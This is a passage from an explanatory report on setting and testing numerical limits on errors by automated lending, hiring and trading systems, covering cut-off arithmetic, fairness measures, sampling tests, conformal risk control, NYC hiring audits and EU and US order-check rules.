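This is positive when *p* is below 10%. A lender that considers only its own profit should therefore refuse anyone with a default risk above 10%. The cut-off looks strict because one default cancels the profit on nine good loans.

If refusing someone who would have repaid also costs that person 200, approving a good applicant is worth 500 in total, 300 to the lender and 200 to the applicant. Approval is worthwhile when 500 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 2,700 × *p*, so the cut-off rises to 500 / 3,200, or 15.6%. In general, if *G* is the gain from approving a good applicant and *L* is the loss from a default, the cut-off is *G* / (*G* + *L*).

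The lender has no commercial reason to make this change. It would expect to lose 60 on an applicant with a 12% risk of default and about 169 on one with a 15.6% risk. It will probably stay at 10% unless the law or public pressure forces it to count the applicant's loss.

Counting effects on the applicant does not always favour approval, because people who default suffer too. If a default also cost the borrower 500, in fees and a damaged credit record, the cut-off would fall back to 500 / 3,700, or 13.5%. The ranking of applicants is the same in all three versions, and the cut-off differs only because somebody chose to count different losses.

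This calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 10% of the applicants scored at 10% risk actually default. If the true figure is 14%, a lender with a 10% cut-off will approve people on whom it will lose money on average. Calibration can also drift as the economy changes, so a cut-off that was right at launch can be wrong a year later.

### The example lender's limit

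The limit covers only refusals that a proper review would have reversed, such as that of the woman whose income was recorded with a digit missing. Refusing people with a 20% risk of default is not wrongful, even though most of them would repay, because a careful reviewer who applied the lender's rule would refuse them too.

The example lender limits wrongful refusals to 2% of all refusals, or 60 of its 3,000 a month. The 2% is a judgement. The lender might reason that a system with 99% accuracy would reach 2.3% on its own, that a modest second check would bring this down to 2%, and that going much lower would cost more than it was worth. Someone else might choose 1% from the same facts. But once the lender has written the figure down, other people can dispute it and see whether the lender keeps to it.

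The wording of the limit needs as much care as the number. A limit stated only as a percentage allows more wrongful refusals as the business grows. If refusals doubled to 6,000, 2% would allow 120 wrongful ones. The lender could also improve its percentage by attracting more applications that it can easily and correctly refuse. It therefore sets the limit at 2% or 60 people a month, whichever is lower. It must also say who decides whether a refusal was wrongful, and it chooses an experienced loan officer who sees the full file but not the model's score.

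The lender needs a second limit, on missed harm, because it could meet the first one by approving everybody. It might allow no more than 1% of its 7,000 monthly approvals, or 70, to go to people who plainly cannot afford the loan.

Sixty wrongful refusals a month still affect 720 people a year. The limit sets the point at which the lender must treat the errors as a fault in the system rather than as individual mistakes. It does not make the refusals acceptable to the people who receive them, and each of them should still be able to get the decision corrected.

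A single fault could use up the allowance quickly. The payslip fault described earlier produced 50 faulty records a day. If a third of them led to wrongful refusals, the total would pass 60 on the fourth day, but a monthly report might not show this for weeks. Some limits therefore have to cover hours or days. Trading firms need theirs to work within fractions of a second.

### Limits for groups

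An overall limit can hide large differences between groups of people. The best-known numerical limit on such differences is the four-fifths rule in US hiring, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. To apply it, an employer works out what share of the applicants in each racial, ethnic or sex group it selected, then divides each share by the highest one. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67 and the employer fails the test.

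The ratio is unreliable in small samples. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer picks three men and two women, the ratio is again 0.67, but picking one more woman would make it 1.0. Even if every applicant had the same 25% chance of selection, one group or the other would fall below 0.8 in about 78% of such rounds. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same gap of 30% to 20% would almost never arise by chance.

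In large samples the rule can miss real differences. If an employer selects 20% of 10,000 men and 17% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.85 and the employer passes, even though 300 fewer women were selected, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a screening test, the ratio is 0.92, well within the rule, but the second group fails five times as often.

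The 1978 guidelines partly address this by allowing smaller differences to count when they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones to be discounted when they are based on small numbers. A competent audit therefore reports the ratio, a significance test and the number of people affected.

The rule has never been a law, and courts treat it as a rule of thumb. An employer that passes can still lose a case, and one that fails can defend its test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The underlying ban on practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and Congress made it explicit there in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. That made federal enforcement less likely, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private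 applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley is doing over age, race and disability. New York City separately requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish selection ratios, but does not set a minimum ratio.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The four-fifths rule compares how often groups succeed and does not measure errors. A lender might prefer to compare error rates, but there are several kinds, and in most real conditions they cannot all be equal across groups.

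Suppose the example lender's 10,000 applicants are split equally between two groups. Under the lender's rule, the system should refuse 20% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. In each group, it refuses 98% of the people it should, and 2% of its refusals are wrongful.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Should be refused | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Refused | 1,000 | 2,000 |
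| Wrongful refusals | 20 | 40 |
| Wrongful refusals as a share of all refusals | 2% | 2% |
| Good applicants wrongfully refused | 20 of 4,000 (0.5%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Share of applicants approved | 80% | 60% |

The lender meets its limit exactly, with 60 wrongful refusals, and a refusal is equally reliable in both groups. But a good applicant in group B is almost three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The lower approval rate is 75% of the higher one, so the lender would also fail the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to lending.

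Better engineering short of perfection would not remove the conflict. The earlier formula for wrongful removals can be turned round to show why. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of bad cases that the system catches and *w* the share of adverse decisions that are wrongful, then the share of good cases that it gets wrong is

*f* = *c* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × *w* / (1 − *w*)

If *c* and *w* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, *f* must also differ. The only exceptions are a system that never wrongly refuses anyone and one that catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, in a study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

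Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. Their three conditions were that the scores should be calibrated within each group, that the people who turn out badly should have the same average score in both groups, and that the people who turn out well should too. If the first average is *x* and the second is *y*, the average score over everyone in a group with base rate *b* is *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, and calibration requires this to equal *b*. If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the model would have to predict every case perfectly.

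No one disputes these theorems, but people disagree about what follows from them. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness does not require satisfying most of the measures. He imagined people who each carry a coin with a known bias, and a predictor that forecasts each toss from the bias alone. That predictor is clearly fair, yet if the people are sorted into two rooms with different mixes of coins, it violates nearly every measure except calibration. The argument is strong when the probabilities are known, but weaker for lending, where the 40% in group B might reflect thin credit records or past discrimination as well as real differences in the ability to repay.

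A lender therefore has to choose which measure to limit and explain the choice. The share of good applicants wrongfully refused is a sensible choice because it measures the risk to people who have done nothing to deserve a refusal. To keep this share below 1% in every group, the example lender would have to cut group B's wrongful refusals from 40 to fewer than 30. It should still publish the other measures, so that people who would have limited a different one can see the results for it.

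It may not have the data to do so. US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race on an ordinary loan application, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses, which adds errors.

### The case against numbers

Some specialists in fundamental rights think that setting a numerical limit on harm is a mistake. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, sets out a method without scores in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026). He wrote it in May for the Commission's research directorate, as advice to scientists applying for EU research money. It is not official guidance on the AI Act, but it attracted attention in November because banks will soon have to do a similar assessment.

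Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method in which the assessor rates the risk to each right, such as privacy or equal treatment, separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to remedy. The assessor gives no numerical scores and does not average the results across rights.

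In APDCAT's interview about a related model he developed in Catalonia (*Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*), Mantelero explained that he chose four levels because people given three or five tend to pick the middle one. He prefers descriptions to mathematics because that is how lawyers usually assess rights. His main objection to totals is that a composite index lets a good result on one right make up for a bad result on another. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) criticises the scoring systems of the Canadian government and the Council of Europe on this ground. A credit model that protected privacy extremely well could earn a respectable total while discriminating against women, whose legal claim would be just as strong.

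Averaging would also require weights, and there is no agreed way to set them. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that rights are difficult to rank in the abstract, although a ranking may be defensible for a particular use of a system.

There is also a technical objection to numbering the levels and then adding or multiplying them, a common practice that *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) examines. If low is 1 and very high is 4, a harm of low likelihood and very high severity scores 1 × 4 = 4, the same as one of medium likelihood and medium severity, 2 × 2. But the numbers only rank the levels. "Very high" is not necessarily four times as bad as "low", so equal scores don't show that the two risks are equal.

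These are good reasons not to add up different kinds of harm, but much weaker reasons not to limit one kind of error. The example lender's 60 wrongful refusals are a count of people, which does not require anyone to weigh privacy against equality. The objections do apply to the monetary value of 200 that the lender put on each refusal, so it is safer to state the limit as a number of people and use the monetary value only to choose the cut-off.

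Describing risk in words also has a serious weakness, because nobody can check an unstated limit. If an assessor rates the risk of wrongful refusal as "medium", the lender could be wrongly refusing 1% or 10% of people, and a later audit could not show that the rating was false. The assessor must have had some idea of where medium ends and high begins, so leaving the threshold unwritten only hides it. Mantelero himself says the result will always depend on the expert's skill and judgement. Orwat and colleagues, who share many of his doubts about quantifying rights, nevertheless think regulators need criteria clear enough to prevent arbitrary assessments.

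Article 9 of the AI Act already settles part of the argument for providers by requiring thresholds for testing. The matter is less settled for deployers. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the rights assessment that the example lender will have to complete. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and deployers will have to use the final version.

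The two approaches can work together. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a first stage of conditions that no good score can offset, such as the absence of clear discrimination and an independent way to get errors corrected. A system that fails any of them does not launch. Systems that pass go on to a second stage, which compares them by measures such as accuracy, errors by group and the speed of response to incidents. The example lender could use the same two stages, applying its 2% limit in the second. Under the proposal, assessors also cannot mark a condition as satisfied when the data are insufficient. A lender that had never had a sample of its refusals re-examined would have to leave the entry for wrongful refusals blank.

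## Testing before launch whether the limit is met

The example lender can test before launch whether it will keep to its 2% limit by running the system on recent applications, picking some of the refusals at random and giving the full files to its experienced loan officer. The officer's verdicts are evidence about all the refusals, including the unchecked ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how many files the officer reads and how many wrongful refusals the officer finds.

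### How many refusals to check

Suppose the officer reads *n* files and finds no wrongful refusals. If the true rate were exactly 2%, each file would have a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance of *n* sound files in a row would be 0.98ⁿ. The lender wants this to be no more than 5%, so that a system at the limit would rarely look so good by luck:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

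The officer therefore has to read 149 files. If all of them are sound, the lender can say the rate is below 2% at 95% confidence, which means a system with a rate of 2% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. The result does not mean there is a 95% chance that this system is within the limit.

If the officer finds *k* wrongful refusals, the lender uses the binomial distribution to calculate the chance of finding *k* or fewer if the true rate were 2%, and again looks for the smallest sample that brings this chance to 5% or less.

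| Wrongful refusals found | Files needed | Share found wrongful | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 0.4% | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 0.8% | 46% |

Even a system with half the permitted error rate would fail the test more than half the time at all four sample sizes. The lender planned to add a second check to cut its error rate from 2.3% to 2%, but a system with a true rate of 2% would fail about 95% of the time. To show that its system is under the limit, the lender needs one with an error rate well below it, and preferably a larger sample. With 1,000 files and up to 12 wrongful refusals allowed, a system with a true rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time.

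The lender should also fix the sample size before it starts. Suppose it reads 149 files, extends the test to 236 if it finds one wrongful refusal, in the hope of finding no more, and keeps extending it in this way up to 386. A system with a true rate of 2% would then have about an 11% chance of passing at some point, more than double what the lender intended.

This arithmetic assumes the officer makes no mistakes. If the officer spots only half of the wrongful refusals, a clean sample of 149 shows that the rate is below 4%, not 2%. The officer also needs to see the original documents, because someone who read only the database record of the woman with the car loan would see an income of 3,600 and agree with the refusal.

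### Separate samples for each group

If a minority group makes up a tenth of the refusals, a sample of 149 will include about 15 of its members. Finding no wrongful refusals among 15 people shows only that the group's rate is below 18%. To show that it is below 2%, the officer has to read 149 refusals from that group.

Testing several groups also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If five groups all had a true rate of 2%, the chance of at least one passing would be more than one in five. The lender can compensate by testing each group at 99% confidence, which takes 228 clean files per group, or 1,140 for all five.

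Pooling different jobs can hide problems, just as pooling groups can. Across all the applications in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above four-fifths. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The 10.6% is corrected for chance results among the hundreds of positions tested, and the uncorrected figure is 17.6%. The researchers think they underestimated the problem, because they could test only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and most applicants had not stated theirs.

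### The outcomes nobody sees

The loan officer can judge whether a refusal followed the lender's rule, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. Employers face the same gap, which researchers call the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. If a model wrongly predicts that a whole class of people, such as the self-employed, won't repay, the lender refuses them and collects no evidence that they would. The error can then persist indefinitely, because retraining the model on the lender's records doesn't correct it.

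Content moderation mostly avoids this problem, because a reviewer can compare a removed post with the rules without knowing what would have happened if it had stayed up. Lending and hiring have three partial remedies.

The cheapest test is the blind re-review that the lender already plans. It finds data errors and misapplied rules, but it can't reveal that a rule is wrong. If loan officers have always distrusted irregular incomes, they will tend to agree with a model trained on loans their predecessors approved.

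Random approvals give a more accurate estimate. The lender approves a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse and waits to see who repays. At the earlier figures of 300 gained on a good loan and 2,700 lost on a default, 200 loans to people with an average default risk of 25% would lose about 90,000. Even then, the lender could place the true risk only between about 19% and 31%, and it might wait a year or more for the answer. Some borrowers would also end up with debts they could not pay, which responsible-lending rules may forbid. A lender can cut the cost by approving only people just below the cut-off, but then it learns nothing about those further down. An employer can similarly interview a random few of the candidates its system rejected. This costs much less, although an interview only predicts how someone would do the job.

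Matched test applications don't require outcome data. The tester creates pairs of applications that differ in one respect, usually a name that suggests race or sex, and compares the decisions. Patrick Kline and his co-authors sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies in the largest such study of US employers, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalyse. Kline and his co-authors found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of the jobs.

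This method can show that a system treats two equal candidates differently, but not whether it judged either one correctly. It also detects only discrimination that depends on the detail the tester changed. The pymetrics games contained no names, so a test that swapped names would have found nothing. Yet some of the models recommended far fewer Black applicants.

### Referring uncertain cases

If the lender's system fails the test, the lender can still use it for the cases where it is most confident and pass the rest to people. This is called referral, and computer scientists call it selective classification or selective prediction. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with formalising the technique for deep neural networks in 2017. A selection function *g*(*x*) equals 1 if the system decides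 case *x* and 0 if it refers the case. The designer tries to make *g*(*x*) equal 1 for as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among those cases below a target.

As with Meta's removal figures, the denominator matters. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the risk over all cases from the risk among those the system decides. If the lender's system made only 100 automatic refusals in a month and ten were wrongful, the risk would be 0.1% over all cases but 10% among those the system decided, five times the limit.

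The lender still has to choose how confident the system must be. If the lender tries many settings on the same test data and keeps the one with the lowest error, that low error will probably be partly due to luck. Two algorithms correct for this. Both work with any model without retraining it, and both need calibration data, which is a set of reviewed cases not used in training.

### Conformal risk control

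*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts with a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. For the lender, λ could be how far below the cut-off a score must fall before the system refuses someone without referring the case. The other inputs are a limit α, *n* calibration cases and a loss for each case, which cannot exceed a maximum *B*. The lender's loss is 1 for a wrongful automatic refusal and 0 for anything else, so *B* is 1.

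For each setting, the lender works out the average loss *R*(λ) on the calibration cases. It then picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

(*n* × *R*(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Adding *B* assumes the worst possible outcome for the next, unseen case. The lender's ceiling of 60 wrongful refusals among 10,000 applications gives an α of 0.6%. With 1,000 reviewed applications, the lender can choose the least cautious setting that wrongly refuses no more than five of them, because (5 + 1) / 1,001 is just under 0.6%.

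The method guarantees that the expected loss on a new case is at most α. This is an average over all the calibration sets that the lender might have drawn, so a particular set can lead to a setting with an expected loss above α. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumour tissue that a model missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have gone over 10%.

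The guarantee also requires that the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Wrongful refusals per application meet this condition, because a more cautious system makes fewer refusals of every kind. The wrongful share of refusals doesn't meet it, because that share can rise even as refusals fall. For example, if greater caution cut automatic refusals from 3,000 to 1,000 and wrongful ones from 60 to 25, the wrongful share would rise from 2% to 2.5%. In such cases the original method can miss its target by a wide margin.

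The correction in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the choice of setting depends on any single calibration case, then tightens the limit by that amount. Angelopoulos tested it with 1,000 calibration images on an image classifier that had to be right on 90% of the photographs it chose to label. The correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from very slightly below 90% to slightly above.

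### Learn then Test

A regulator or a careful lender may want a stronger guarantee than a limit met on average. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that keeps the chance of choosing a setting that exceeds the limit below a stated level δ, such as 5%. The method can be applied directly to the share of refusals that are wrongful.

Before looking at the calibration data, the lender lists the settings it would consider. For each setting, it calculates how likely a result as good as the observed one would be if the true wrongful share were above 2%. For a simple count of errors, this is the binomial calculation used earlier for sample sizes. In fixed sequence testing, the lender tests the settings from most to least cautious and stops at the first one where this probability exceeds δ. It can use any setting that passed.

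| Setting | Automatic refusals reviewed | Wrongful | Share wrongful | Chance of so few if the true share were 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 600 | 5 | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Least cautious | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 19% |

With δ at 5%, the lender can use the middle setting. The least cautious one fails although its observed share is below 2%, because 12 out of 800 could easily be luck. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, so each setting's p-value would have to be below 1.7%, and only the most cautious setting would pass. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing, and the lender has no statistical basis for automatic refusals.

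The stronger guarantee leads to more referrals. In Angelopoulos's 2026 experiment, Learn then Test was much more cautious than either version of conformal risk control, and its results varied more from one calibration set to the next. If the middle setting made the lender's system refer 40% of the people it would otherwise have refused, there would be 1,200 referrals a month, or 60 a day. That is enough work for two or three loan officers reviewing 25 files a day each.

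Neither algorithm covers what happens to those 60 people. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), which combines referral with conformal methods, leaves the referred cases to human review or a more specialised model and gives no guarantee for them. People are also likely to get hard cases wrong, so the lender has to test its human reviewers' decisions separately and count their errors towards the 2%.

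### When new cases differ from the test cases

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Learn then Test requires all the cases to be independent draws from the same population. Conformal risk control needs a slightly weaker condition, called exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information.

The overall rate of wrongful refusals can rise after launch because the mix of applicants changes. Suppose that 10% of the refusals in the lender's test were of self-employed people, and that 8% of those refusals were wrongful, compared with 1% for everyone else. The overall rate would be 1.7%, within the limit. If an advertising campaign then raised the self-employed share of refusals to 30%, the overall rate would rise to 3.1%, even though the system had become no worse at judging either group.

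If the lender knows how the mix of applicants has changed, it can reweight the old test cases, here by counting each self-employed case three times and each other case about 0.78 times. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection for vehicles, this restores the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has shifted. Reweighting does not help when the right answer for a given applicant has changed, as it might in a recession. According to the same study, a designer can also seek a separate guarantee for each subset of the data, but this becomes uninformative when a subset has few cases.

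Other papers make only cautious claims about changing data. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves limits on several quantities at once, including the error among the cases a system decides, but does not claim that they hold when the data shift. It tries the method on a second collection of photographs only as a stress test, and reports that the sample was too small to meet the theory's condition. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that if the kinds of incoming cases begin to shift, the user may have to recalibrate or accept some excess risk, and it points to statistical monitoring that can detect the shift. A guarantee from before launch is therefore best treated as temporary, and nobody knows in advance how long it will hold.

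### Shadow running and staged release

Testing on past applications can't reveal every fault, because the lender has usually cleaned and stored them differently from live ones. In shadow running, the new system scores real applications as they arrive, but the lender still decides them using the existing process. A fault in the software that imports payslips would show up without causing anyone to lose a loan. The loan officers should not see the new system's answers, because they may start to follow them, which would make the comparison unreliable.

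Shadow running also provides some of the missing outcomes. If officers approve people whom the system would have refused, the lender eventually learns how many of them repay. These people are not typical of the system's refusals, since an officer saw some reason to trust them. The lender also still learns nothing about applicants whom both the officers and the system would refuse.

The next step is to let the system decide a small random share of applications. At 5%, the example lender's system would make about 150 refusals in a month, just enough for the 149-file test if the officer reads nearly all of them. The payslip fault that produced 50 faulty records a day at full scale would produce two or three a day. The lender might then go to 25% and later to 100%, each time only after meeting a condition it wrote down beforehand. The share must be random, because a trial limited to one branch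 or to existing customers would test the system on an unusual and perhaps easier group.

EU trading law similarly requires a firm to set limits before it deploys an algorithm. These cover how many instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and how many trading venues it uses. But small samples work less well in trading than in lending, because the worst failures may happen only in unusual markets or at high volume.

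For that reason, trading firms must also stress test their systems. ESMA says in its February 2026 briefing that the systems have to cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It accepts that doubling the messages is fairly simple but that simulating the whole cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed trade, is harder, so for trades it asks for "a reasonable level of assurance". If the example lender's busiest recent day brought 700 applications, the equivalent test would use 1,400. An overloaded lending system might time out while fetching an applicant's records, and the lender should check that the system does not then treat the missing records as a reason to refuse.

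### When to test again

A test result applies to the version the lender tested. ESMA's non-binding briefing lists six kinds of change after which a trading firm should consider testing again. Most have close equivalents in lending.

| Kind of change | ESMA's example | Equivalent at the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A new way to determine price, timing or quantity | A new cut-off |
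| Execution behaviour | Different order types or routing | Automatic refusal where the system used to refer |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Using a car loan model for mortgages |
| Risk controls | New thresholds, alerts or kill switch logic | Removing the check for implausible incomes |
| External dependencies | A new supplier or data feed | A different credit reference agency |
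| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining the machine learning parts | Retraining the model on last year's loans |

Firms must also approve, timestamp and record every material change. This requirement does not catch small recalibrations, which ESMA warns can add up. If the lender compares each month's model only with the previous month's, twelve changes that each alter 0.5% of decisions could all pass as minor, even though by December up to 6% of decisions differ from those of the model the officer tested. The lender can prevent this by keeping a fixed set of reviewed applications, running every new version on it and comparing the decisions with those of the last fully tested version. It could order a full test once, say, 1% of the decisions differ.

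### Controlled tests of language models on CVs

Employers increasingly use large language models to sort CVs. These models are easy to test with matched applications because the tester can run as many as needed. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and three co-authors had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that signalled race and sex. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, these differences could change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

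An employer would struggle to find gaps that small in its own records. It would need nearly 10,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points around a selection rate of 50%. The average pymetrics position received about a quarter of that number in total.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove the differences between groups in a bare test. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both studies, so the numbers may not hold today. But the models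 favoured different racial groups in the two studies, and the second shows that changing the prompt can undo a good result. An employer therefore needs to test the model it will use, with its own instructions and job descriptions, rather than rely on somebody else's test.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit covers only race and sex, and compares how often the tool selects each group. It does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates.

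*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law covers only tools that an employer relies on alone, gives more weight than any other factor, or uses to overrule other evidence. Each employer decides whether its own use qualifies, so two companies with identical software could have different duties. The researchers use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

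Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. An audit with a poor ratio could help somebody bring a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the theoretical maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group's selection ratio was below 0.8. This result and the earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8 can both be true, because each audit report contains many ratios.

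Missing data was the more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was not recorded, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, an assumption they accept is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same make-up as the others, the figure was 28%.

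The law also lets auditors pool results from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or no data from its own applicants. Where real data are scarce, auditors may use test data, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't reveal anything about the tool. For tools that give scores, the audit reports what share of each group scored above the median, so an employer that interviews only the top tenth learns little about the cut-off it uses.

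Enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also rang the city's 311 helpline to ask about automated hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

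## Limits enforced while the system runs

A system can pass every test before launch and start making mistakes a month later, perhaps because a supplier has changed a data feed. Runtime controls are automatic checks that block or slow actions, or refer uncertain cases to people, while the system is running. A firm can use them to limit the size and rate of the system's actions and how far their pattern may drift from normal. Trading has the most developed controls, because a faulty algorithm can send thousands of orders before a person has checked any of them.

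### Checks on every order

The EU's detailed rules are in RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Article 15 requires a firm to check every order before it reaches the market. Suppose a firm trades a share priced at €20, and its largest genuine order in the past year was for 40,000 shares, or €800,000. It might choose these settings:

| Check | What it does | Possible setting |
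|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from the market | Below €19 or above €21 |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth an unusual amount | €2 million |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for an unusual number of shares | 100,000 shares |
| Message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends | 200 a second |
| Execution throttle | Switches a strategy off after a set number of repeats | 50 repeats |

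If a trader types an extra zero and orders 400,000 shares at €20 each, the order is worth €8 million, and both the value limit and the volume limit stop it. The two limits fail in different ways. If a broken data feed showed the price as €0.20, an order for a million shares would appear to cost only €200,000, and only the volume limit would catch it.

The throttle guards against loops, in which each order looks ordinary but repetition causes harm, as at Knight Capital in 2012. Once the strategy reaches its limit, it stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

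Firms usually split a large order, called the parent, into small child orders to avoid moving the price. If the mistaken order for 400,000 shares went out in 100 pieces, each would be worth €80,000 and pass every check. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the size limits to the parent as well, and to keep a running total of the child orders in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending them.

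Sometimes a blocked order is genuine, for instance when a client wants to sell 150,000 shares. Article 15 lets the firm send it, but only as a temporary exception for that specific trade. Risk management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot approve it alone.

Article 16 adds live monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who do not answer to that trader. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Staff can then suspend one algorithm, withdraw from the market or use the kill functionality, which cancels all the firm's unexecuted orders. Alerts cannot replace blocks, because at 200 messages a second the firm could send 1,000 messages before anyone saw a warning, and the five-second limit does not cover the time staff take to respond.

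### The American rule

The United States has a shorter rule with similar aims. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold, that exceed price or size limits, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

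The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rejects "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and immediately cancels it, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. It also warns brokers to coordinate separate control systems. If a customer has a $5 million limit and trades on five exchanges, five uncoordinated systems could let through $25 million. One solution is to give each exchange a limit of $1 million.

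### Hard blocks, soft blocks and where to set them

A hard block stops an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss. ESMA says EU firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones, set at lower thresholds. It does not count a block as hard if the trader or trading desk can lift it, or if the trader can get round it by splitting the order into smaller ones. It recommends that traders have to take a deliberate step to dismiss a soft block, such as retyping the order details. Repeated warnings should also alert monitoring staff.

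Neither the EU nor the US rule sets the numerical limits. The SEC's staff leave the credit and capital thresholds to "reasonable business judgment", but a broker must be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold limits its losses. ESMA expects firms to base their settings on data, taking into account the type of trading, the firm's risk tolerance, and each instrument's volatility and liquidity.

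A firm can test a proposed limit against past orders. In the example above, a limit of €2 million would have blocked no real orders in the past year, but it would let through a mistake two and a half times the size of the largest real order. A limit of €500,000 would catch smaller mistakes but also block some real orders. The firm could set the warning at €500,000 and the hard block at €2 million.

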